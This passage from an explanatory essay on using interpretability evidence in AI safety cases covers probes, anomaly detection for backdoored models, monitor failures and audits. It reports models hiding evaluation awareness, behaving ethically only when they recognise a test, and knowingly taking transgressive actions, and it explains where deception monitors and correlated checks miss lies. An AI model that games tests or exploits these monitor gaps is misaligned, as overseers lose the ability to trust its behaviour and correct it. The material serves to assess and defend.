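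The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Thirty templates filled with 100 names each would provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated prompts. If a developer finds failures, fixes them and runs the same prompts again, the second result doesn't support the limit, because the developer has fitted the system to the test.

A measured failure rate can also be within the tolerance when its upper confidence limit is not. Nine failures in 300 prompts is a rate of 3%, but the 95% upper limit is 5.2%, so this result is not quite enough to show that the true rate is below 5%.

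### Searching for the worst case

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so developers should also search for them. Adversarial circuit evaluation looks for prompts on which a circuit and the full model disagree most. If P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next token y, a common measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)].

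D measures how much the circuit's output probabilities differ from the model's, and is zero when they are identical. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the circuit gives the reverse, D is 1.76. If this happened on one prompt in 1,000 and the circuit matched the model on the rest, the average would be only 0.0018, but ranking the prompts by D would put the failure first. The researcher can then vary the worst prompts by changing names or rearranging sentences, and keep any change that increases D.

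Deliberate searches can find large gaps that random tests miss, as Wang and colleagues' search over sets of heads did. The search should stay within the validity condition. A search that finds no large gap doesn't guarantee that none exists, because a better search might find one.

A proof can guarantee that a model's accuracy is at least some number. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) builds such proofs from explanations of how models work. The models in the study have one attention layer and no MLPs, and their task is to find the largest number in a list. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list, but there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of just four numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which cases matter.

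Suppose, to simplify, that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Let a be the share of attention on that number. Copying it raises the score of the right answer, relative to any wrong one, by at least g, and the other numbers lower it by at most b. The right answer is sure to win if

a·g − (1 − a)·b > 0.

With invented values of a = 0.9, g = 5 and b = 10, the left side is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so the model must be right on every list where these limits hold. The limits come from the weights, so the proof doesn't require running the model on those lists. If the explanation gives so little information about the other numbers that the best available limit is b = 50, the left side becomes −0.5 and the proof fails, even if the model is always right in practice.

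This is why a more faithful explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy and a shorter proof, and why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations. The 2024 experiments gave preliminary support for this link between faithfulness and better proofs. The main obstacle was error that the explanation treats as noise, because the proof has to assume the worst about each piece of noise and these assumptions add up. Estimating the typical error instead might help, but it would give up the guarantee. For a chat model, the developer would also have to formally define the inputs and a correct output, which is hard for something like a harmful request.

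The cheapest tests should usually come first, because an abstraction that fails them may not be worth testing further.

| Test | Main cost | What a good result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Repeating the analysis on about 20 or more random networks, or a single pass for some controls | Rules out explanations that the chosen control would also produce |
| Random sampling | About 3/p prompts without a failure to limit the failure rate to p | The average failure rate on the sampled distribution |
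| Adversarial search | Many runs, and a good way to vary the inputs | The inputs searched, with no guarantee for the rest |
| Counterfactual simulation | A known algorithm, and k times the computation of an ordinary answer | Errors under the kinds of change tested |
| Causal scrubbing | A detailed explanation, and several runs for each test input | Average performance when only the stated information remains |
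| The four axioms | A complete program and translations in both directions, after which testing is cheap | Each step and the final answer, on the sampled distribution |
| Compact proof | A detailed explanation and a formal proof for each model | Every input in the formally defined set |

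## Can a running system tell that it has left the tested range?

Failure rates measured before deployment may no longer apply once users switch to another language or a new kind of task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports this problem in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes got worse on unfamiliar tasks, especially those with long answers, but probes trained on each task separately still worked. The activations still contained information about correctness, but how they relate to it seems to have changed.

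A runtime check looks for departures from the tested range while the system is running. It is useful only if the system acts differently when the check finds one. The system can abstain by ignoring the probe's reading, escalate the input to a slower check or a person, or fall back on a method that doesn't rely on the abstraction.

Ordinary software can check some parts of a validity condition. If a developer tested a steering vector only on single-turn requests in English, the system can switch the vector off when a request is in Welsh or the conversation reaches a second turn. Checks on activations are meant to catch differences that nobody thought to list.

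### Distance from the tested activations

One common check measures how far an activation h is from those seen in testing. If μ is the average of the tested activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

This measures distance relative to how much the tested activations vary in each direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense, but

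d(2, 2) = √[(4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36] = 2.1,

d(2, −2) = √[(4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36] = 6.3.

The second point is much more unusual because the coordinates normally rise and fall together. If the tested activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 1% of them have a distance above 3.03. A threshold of 3.03 would accept the first point and flag the second. Real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly, so developers should set the threshold using held-out inputs.

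A safety filter may need more than one average to detect unfamiliar prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures a prompt's distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt, then uses the smaller of the two, so a familiar kind of harmful prompt doesn't count as unusual.

The distance works better in some models than in others. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on two image classifiers with eight sets of unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 0.894 on a transformer and 0.740 on a convolutional network. Their own method, which compares an image's SAE features with the average features for its predicted class, scored 0.924 and 0.896 respectively. It detected corrupted photographs best in earlier layers and some other sets best in the last layer. A developer who chooses a layer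 by testing one kind of unfamiliar image could therefore miss another kind.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

On unfamiliar inputs, an SAE may reconstruct activations poorly, or need many features that are rarely active. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine both signs in one score:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ z_i log[(1 − p_i) / p_i].

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, s is the median error on the SAE's training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. A feature active half the time adds nothing to the score. At a strength of 1, a feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6, and one active 0.01% of the time adds 9.2.

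To test the idea, the researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 on stories without typos, so that any typo would be new to it. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active at layer 6. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and increased the number of active features. These results show that the signal and the errors increase together on average, but not that the score can identify which questions the model will get wrong.

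*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses reconstruction error to decide whether to steer an image model. It measures this error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is above 1 when the SAE does worse than guessing the average activation. Steering without this check made the model substantially worse on some unfamiliar datasets, including one of aircraft, where the SAE reconstructed activations unreliably. When the error is too high, the system can simply leave the model unsteered.

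A running system could also count how many active features were absent from a calibration set, a warning sign suggested by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026). The paper puts an upper limit on a language model's average loss by combining the model's loss when it runs on reconstructions that use only features seen in the calibration set, the average change in loss caused by reconstruction, and a penalty for how often new inputs need other features. The limit itself can't detect a departure from the tested range, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The best layer for counting unseen features may again depend on the model, because later layers gave much tighter limits in Llama-3-8B but made little difference in GPT-2 small.

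Low reconstruction error doesn't rule out absorption, which can leave a feature inactive when its concept is present. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), training an SAE to reconstruct activations also doesn't guarantee how its features will behave on other data.

### When two readouts disagree

A system can also read the same fact in two ways and treat disagreement as a warning. *Legible Failures* (2026) applies this to errors where a model confuses which items in a prompt belong together. A probe reads the pairing from the model's activations, and if it disagrees with the model's answer, the method adjusts the activations. This raised accuracy on all eight models tested. In a second test, the probe did better than the model's own confidence on all six models, without retraining, when any one of the vocabulary, the distracting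 text or the amount of interference changed. When two of these changed at once, it did better on five of the six.

Checking whether two readouts disagree works best when they are wrong on different inputs. Suppose each readout gives a yes-or-no output and is wrong on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of inputs and are both wrong on only 0.25%. If they are both wrong on the same 4% of inputs, they disagree on just 2%, and the check misses most of the errors.

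Several trained copies of a monitor may not be independent enough to catch more failures than one. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained five guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe conversations. The combined monitor flagged a conversation if the highest of the five scores was above a threshold. It caught 37.1% of unfamiliar failures, compared with 38.8% for a single guard model, because the scores were highly correlated.

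### Unusual inputs and failing abstractions

An abstraction can still work on an unusual input, and it can fail on one that looks ordinary. In experiments that show how much this matters, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, then measured how many of those failures each monitor caught. Each monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The second monitor in the table adds a Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the guard model's activations, to the model's score.

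| Conversations | Flagged by the guard model | Flagged with the distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Deception about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven kinds of failure | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The distance helped most with jailbreaks, but the combined monitor still missed nearly all the insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. If so, the activations from a new kind of failure can resemble familiar ones, so both the guard model and the distance check can miss it.

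Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance cut false alarms in Swahili to 7.6%, while the share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%. This makes the check much more practical, but it doesn't show that the guard model works in Swahili. The Swahili test contained only harmless conversations, so a guard model that could not recognise any threat in Swahili would also have had no false alarms. Before silencing such an alarm, a developer should also test the monitor on harmful examples of the new kind.

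Familiar-looking activations are even weaker evidence of safety when someone is trying to avoid detection, because inputs optimised against a check can defeat it.

### The same behaviour for a different reason

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed checking why a model behaves as it does, instead of whether its input is unusual. Its example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On trusted inputs, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. But a robber could swap it for a fake between two frames of video, and the predicted images would look the same.

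Mechanistic anomaly detection has two steps. First, researchers explain how the model's internal computation produces the prediction on trusted inputs. Then, when the model makes the same prediction on a new input, they test whether that explanation still applies. In symbols, if f(x) measures the behaviour on input x, the question is how much of

f(x) − (average of f on trusted inputs)

the normal explanation accounts for. If it accounts for too little, the system flags the input, even if the input and the output both look ordinary.

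The explanation is hard to find. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, although it thought causal scrubbing might provide one. It also thought there was a good chance that explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible to find. Experiments have therefore used substitutes that are easier to compute.

The research group EleutherAI trained models to answer correctly for a character called Alice and to use an unreliable rule for one called Bob. It fitted anomaly detectors to easy questions put to Alice, then tested whether they could pick out Bob's answers among hard questions put to both. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 in the original version, where a detector could succeed by detecting the name alone. When each character had many names, the best detector that judged each input as it arrived scored 0.87, while one that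 could analyse the whole unlabelled test set at once scored 0.94.

Later results were weaker. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. The table gives the average AUROC of the paper's detectors on four tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
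| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detector for city populations in Llama scored only 0.581, although the model had learned to answer differently for the two characters. The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counted SAE features never seen in the trusted data, so using both would add little. Detectors based on the estimated effects of ablations were less similar (0.60), but simply combining them with the activation detectors did not improve performance.

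Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, get closer to ARC's idea by changing the model's weights slightly, about 1,000 times in the language model tests. Each time, they measure the model's loss on its original answer to the new input and on its answers to trusted inputs. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation,

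score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr[loss(x), loss(z)],

and a low score is a warning.

The test used backdoors, which are behaviours a model is trained to show only in response to a trigger. Here the trigger made the model give a hostile reply.

| Trigger and model | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
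| The user is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The result in the last row is the most impressive, because the model has to infer the user's job from a biography and nothing about the prompt is obviously strange. But researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately, so the results are weaker evidence about unwanted mechanisms that arise in ordinary training. The method also needs trusted inputs for which the model is known to give good answers and to have normal internal processing. A simple nearest-neighbour method was better at spotting unfamiliar images that were fairly similar to the training data, scoring 0.906 compared with 0.865 for this method.

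It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast check first and sending only the suspicious inputs to the slow one. If the fast check flags 1% of inputs, the average time per input on Gemma is 0.1 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.22 seconds.

This saves time only if the slower check runs just on inputs that the faster one flags. For the software engineer trigger, the first check's AUROC is 0.554. If the scores for ordinary and triggered inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs would flag only about 2% of triggered ones. To catch more of them, the developer would have to flag far more inputs or also send a random sample to the second check.

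### Adapting a feature dictionary to new data

Once a system has noticed a lasting change in its inputs, developers may be able to update the abstraction instead of abandoning it. In May 2026 Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, proposed a quick way to do this for SAEs and transcoders. They start from the observation that on new data, a model's activations vary mainly along different directions from those the dictionary learned. They call the mismatch the faithfulness gap,

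Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

where Π_new is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the main subspace of the new activations, and Π_dict does the same for the dictionary's main subspace. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If the two subspaces are lines separated by an angle θ, then Δ = √2 sin θ. A rotation of 30° gives a gap of 0.71, and an activation along the new line would lose sin² 30° = 25% of its squared length when projected onto the old one.

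The method first rotates the dictionary's directions to fit the new activations, changing them as little as possible. It then adjusts individual directions to improve the reconstructions. It needs about 2,048 unlabelled activations. For GPT-2 small it takes 0.5 seconds, compared with about 39 minutes to retrain a dictionary, and for Pythia-1.4B it takes 2.9 seconds, compared with about 4 hours.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the 32 most important features and recorded how far the model's score for its prediction fell, on a normalised scale. A larger fall suggests the features account for more of the prediction.

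| Model and dictionary | New text | Before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, transcoder | Prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE | Financial filings | 0.667 | 0.809 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | Financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE | Prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.789 | 0.794 |

The gains were substantial in the smaller models but tiny in Llama, the only larger model tested. The size of the gap was also a poor predictor of faithfulness. For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.74 to 0.44. Using both steps left a gap of 1.59 but raised the score to 0.96.

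The method leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same features are active at the same strengths as before, and it can't repair a feature that fails to activate on new examples of its concept. It changes the features' directions, which changes the effect of ablating a feature or steering with it. A developer would have to retest the old labels on the new text before relying on them.

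## What can a safety case claim from this evidence?

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from tests and runtime checks is good enough to justify deploying a system. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three basic parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is anything that establishes relevant facts, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

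Suppose an engineer claims that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. The evidence is a test with 50 tonnes, and the argument is that a bridge that held 50 tonnes will hold 40. The argument assumes, without evidence, that the steel has not corroded since the test. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine one of the steps. For example, the test may have taken place in summer, and some steel becomes brittle in the cold. The engineer can respond by testing the bridge in winter, limiting the claim to warm weather, or openly accepting the remaining risk.

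A validity condition sets the scope of a safety case's claim, and each part of the condition suggests a defeater. If the condition names one checkpoint, then "the developer has retrained the model" is a defeater. If it covers only English conversations, then "some users write in Welsh" is another.

Every abstraction is false in some of its details, so a safety case can't require it to be exactly true. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" for such a useful simplification, and ask developers to show that each one is true enough for the decision it supports. A probe might be accurate enough to choose which conversations a person should review first, but not to be the only check on an agent that controls a power station.

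### An overbroad claim about a deception probe

Suppose a company trains a probe to tell a model's honest replies from its dishonest ones. The probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out examples and flags nothing in 10,000 test conversations. The company writes, "Our model does not deceive users, because our deception probe found no deception."

This claim covers every kind of deception, in every conversation, by every future version of the model. Earlier results make several defeaters credible:

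| Defeater | Why it is credible | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects something that merely accompanied lies in its training data | A truth probe reversed when a model began lying to rivals | Test cases in which the two come apart |
| It misses other kinds of lie | Probes trained on ordinary false statements were close to chance on sycophantic lies | A separate miss rate for each kind |
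| It ranks replies well, but its threshold is wrong | One probe with an AUROC of 0.936 caught none of 139 lies | Error rates at the threshold in use |
| A conversation changes what the probe's direction tracks | A factuality direction reversed after a long conversation about chakras | Tests on realistic conversations, and a runtime check |
| An update changes the scores | One update raised false alarms from 1% to 15% | A new test after each update |
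| The 10,000 conversations contained no lies | Nobody checked | Known lies added to the test |

The last defeater is the most basic, because a broken probe that never raises an alarm would have produced the same result.

### A claim the evidence could support

The company could claim much less. Suppose the model answers customers' questions about their accounts. The details below are invented, but a real claim would need to be about as specific.

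| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The monitor sends at least 80% of the model's lies to a human reviewer before the customer sees them |
| Checkpoint | One named set of weights, with a fixed system prompt and fixed tools |
| Definition of a lie | The reply contradicts an account record in the prompt, and the model reports that record correctly when an auditor asks about it separately |
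| Inputs | Customer conversations in English of up to ten turns, with no role play |
| Error rates | At the fixed threshold, the probe misses at most 20% of each of three kinds of lie (about fees, about actions the model took, and false denials of knowledge) and flags at most 1% of honest replies, each with 95% confidence |
| Runtime check | Software detects other languages and longer conversations, and a distance check flags unusual activations |
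| Fallback | If the runtime check raises an alarm or the probe stops working, a person reviews every reply; if reviewers fall behind, the system gives only scripted answers |
| Expiry | After any change to the weights, system prompt or tools, and after 90 days in any case |
| Withdrawal | If a monthly test with known lies puts the miss rate above 20%, or staff discover a kind of lie that the probe usually misses |

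Suppose the probe missed 28 of 200 independent lies of the hardest kind. Its miss rate would be 14%, with a 95% upper limit of about 19%, so the result would be just good enough. If the probe also flagged 10 of 2,000 honest replies, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would be about 0.85%.

These rates also determine how much work the reviewers have. If the model writes 100,000 replies a month and one in 10,000 is a lie, about 10 will be lies. The monitor should send at least eight of them to reviewers, along with up to 1,000 honest replies. A reviewer who sees over a hundred honest replies for every lie may start approving them without reading carefully. If reviewers recognise 90% of the lies they see, the system stops only 72% of all lies (0.8 × 0.9). The company therefore needs evidence about its reviewers as well as its probe.

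The claim doesn't imply that the model is honest, or that the probe has found the mechanism behind its lies. It also depends on an assumption about where the 200 test lies came from. If the company instructed the model to tell them, the probe might do worse on lies the model tells without instructions.

The expiry rule is harder to apply when a company uses another developer's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that the developer may update the model and the company can't control this. The company would need access to a fixed version, or at least notice of every change. If the developer won't give it access to activations, it can't use a probe at all.

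### What developers have inferred from audits

The best-known use of interpretability in a safety assessment cast doubt on a reassuring result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that someone is testing it, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

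This is good evidence that the original result was not a reliable guide to the model's behaviour outside tests, but much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%. Nanda and colleagues describe the steering as a partial remedy, so removing all of the model's awareness of being tested might have revealed more misalignment. Steering can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to its label, which could have made the rate too high. A safety case could claim that the model misbehaved in about 8% of these tests with this vector at this strength. To estimate the rate in deployment, the auditors would also need evidence from realistic tasks that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

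Later audits looked for evaluation awareness that models don't express. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

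Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, now include conclusions about what a model was aware of. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. This conclusion depends on the readings tracking the model's view of its own action, but a feature that responds to any text about rule-breaking would also be active. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that the model's awareness of being evaluated was significant and that the model did not always verbalise it.

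For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the readings connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, the 43% could include many trivial changes or a few that hid serious misbehaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was more informative here because it compared behaviour with and without the vector.

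In such investigations, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of SAE feature activations, according to Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. As with the dead salmon, some of these could seem to explain a behaviour by chance, so an auditor should test a feature with an intervention or on new transcripts before putting it in a safety case.

Incidents can also change an assessment. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests became known.

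Anthropic's interpretability team has reorganised its work around uses like these. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models increasingly do reasoning that they don't write down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

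If written reasoning becomes less informative, safety cases will have to rely more on activations. But the UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

### Lessons from the review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. Behavioural tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Many of the same questions would apply to a safety case based on a probe.

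Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the published case. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked three questions about the evidence:

- **Proxy validity:** do the tests measure the ability that the claim is about? Researchers also call this construct validity.
- **Performance:** do the results robustly show that the model does badly on these tests?
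- **Transfer:** do the results support a claim about the model in deployment?

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The results for situational awareness were similar. The reviewers chose not to combine the evidence into a single number, partly because their main doubts were about construct validity and transfer.

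Likewise, testing the deception probe on another 2,000 instructed lies would give a more precise miss rate, but it would not show that instructed lies resemble spontaneous ones, which a reviewer may doubt. The company would do better to collect even a few spontaneous lies.

Many of the reviewers' other objections concerned scope. The published case doesn't make clear whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" means a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also doesn't explain how long the argument should remain valid, which is particularly important because developers want to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack. The reviewers recommend stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, as the withdrawal rule for the probe is meant to do.

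They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code. Neither case involved concealment. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties. Both were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerned misaligned models. But the CrowdStrike case shows that privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls can be enough to cause severe harm.

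The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. They had limited contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to make a deployment decision. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, which made these problems easier to find.

### How much is a clean result worth?

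Neel Nanda has said that, with this kind of evidence, finding misalignment tells us more than failing to find it. Suppose an audit finds a problem in 60% of misaligned models and raises a false alarm about 5% of aligned ones. If we think beforehand that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, finding a problem raises that chance to 57%, while finding nothing lowers it only to 4.5%.

The asymmetry depends on these rates. If the audit would find a problem in 99% of misaligned models, a clean result would lower the chance that the model is misaligned to about 0.1%. To measure this rate, researchers need a positive control, a model known to have the problem. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden misaligned objective, then had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits could catch a model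 trained to sabotage the company overtly. Such controls make a clean audit more meaningful, but a model that hides its sabotage would be harder to catch.

The frequency of the harm matters too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a red-team test, in which people try to make a model misbehave, can change the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose the model's rate of harmful replies is either p or half of p. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

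Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

We multiply the odds of the higher rate by this number, so a value below 1 is evidence for the lower rate. If exactly one prompt produces harm, the ratio is

Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, the results are:

| Rates compared | Ratio after no harm | Ratio after one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
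| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even one harmful reply favours the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate of 1%. In the last row, a clean result is almost no evidence for the lower rate. A single harmful reply is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher rate is below about 0.13%. So Nanda's asymmetry applies to rare harms but can reverse for common ones.

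The strength of the evidence also depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a model *cannot* produce some harmful output, one reproducible example refutes the claim, but a test of ordinary size that finds no examples provides little support for it.

The required number of prompts depends on how much worse it would be to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a clean result has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. According to Kaur, this takes 915 prompts in the first row and 92,097 in the last. Like the limits from random sampling, these figures apply only if the test prompts resemble those in deployment.

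A skilled search can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign reduces the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. If it succeeded against 90% of both, it would be a poor test despite its high success rate, because its failure wouldn't change those odds. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt after seeing the previous replies.

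Kaur doesn't calculate such limits for interpretability evidence, but the same reasoning applies. Before citing a clean probe reading, a developer needs to know how often the probe flags deception when it is present and when it is absent.

### When several imperfect methods fail together

Combining methods, such as by comparing two readouts, works best when the methods fail on different inputs. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of lies. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of lies (0.1³) get past all three. But suppose 5% of lies have some property that defeats all three monitors, and their other misses are independent. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but about 5% of lies now get past all three. A fourth monitor with the same weakness would barely lower that figure.

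Evidence from a linear probe, an SAE feature and a written description of the activations may not be independent. If all three come from the same layer, they could all miss a lie that the model doesn't represent there. They could also all miss spontaneous lies if developers chose them using the same instructed lies.

Evaluation awareness can create a similar dependence between tests. If a model's policy is to behave well whenever it recognises a test, a hundred different tests may mostly measure that policy. Kaur calls this a bottleneck, because all the tests together can't reveal more about the model's safety than its behaviour under that policy does.

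For the customer-service model, a payment log would be a better second check than another probe. If the model falsely tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the log will show no payment, whatever the model's activations look like. The log can't detect lies about why the company charged a fee, so the company still needs the probe for those.

The company can measure how often two checks miss the same false statements. Suppose that out of 200 false statements about refunds, the probe misses 28 and the log check misses 20 because of delayed or incomplete records. If the misses are independent, both checks should miss about three of the same statements (28 × 20 / 200). If they miss 15 of the same statements, they probably share a weakness, and the safety case should use the measured rate of joint misses. That rate applies only to the kinds of lies in the test, and both checks could miss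 a new kind.

Some shared weaknesses are organisational. For example, the same team might choose the test cases, label the lies and decide whether the results are good enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that testing a product is not enough for high-stakes deployment without assurance about the developer's processes and organisation.

### Guarantees for bounded domains

A developer can make stronger claims if it can list every permitted input. Suppose a model decides refund requests from a form with 20 product types, 366 possible values for the number of days since purchase, and 10 reasons. The developer can test all 73,200 possible forms. If every answer follows the refund policy, and the software always gives the same answer to the same form and rejects any other input, the developer can claim that the model follows the policy on every permitted input. The developer doesn't need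 to explain how the model works to support this claim.

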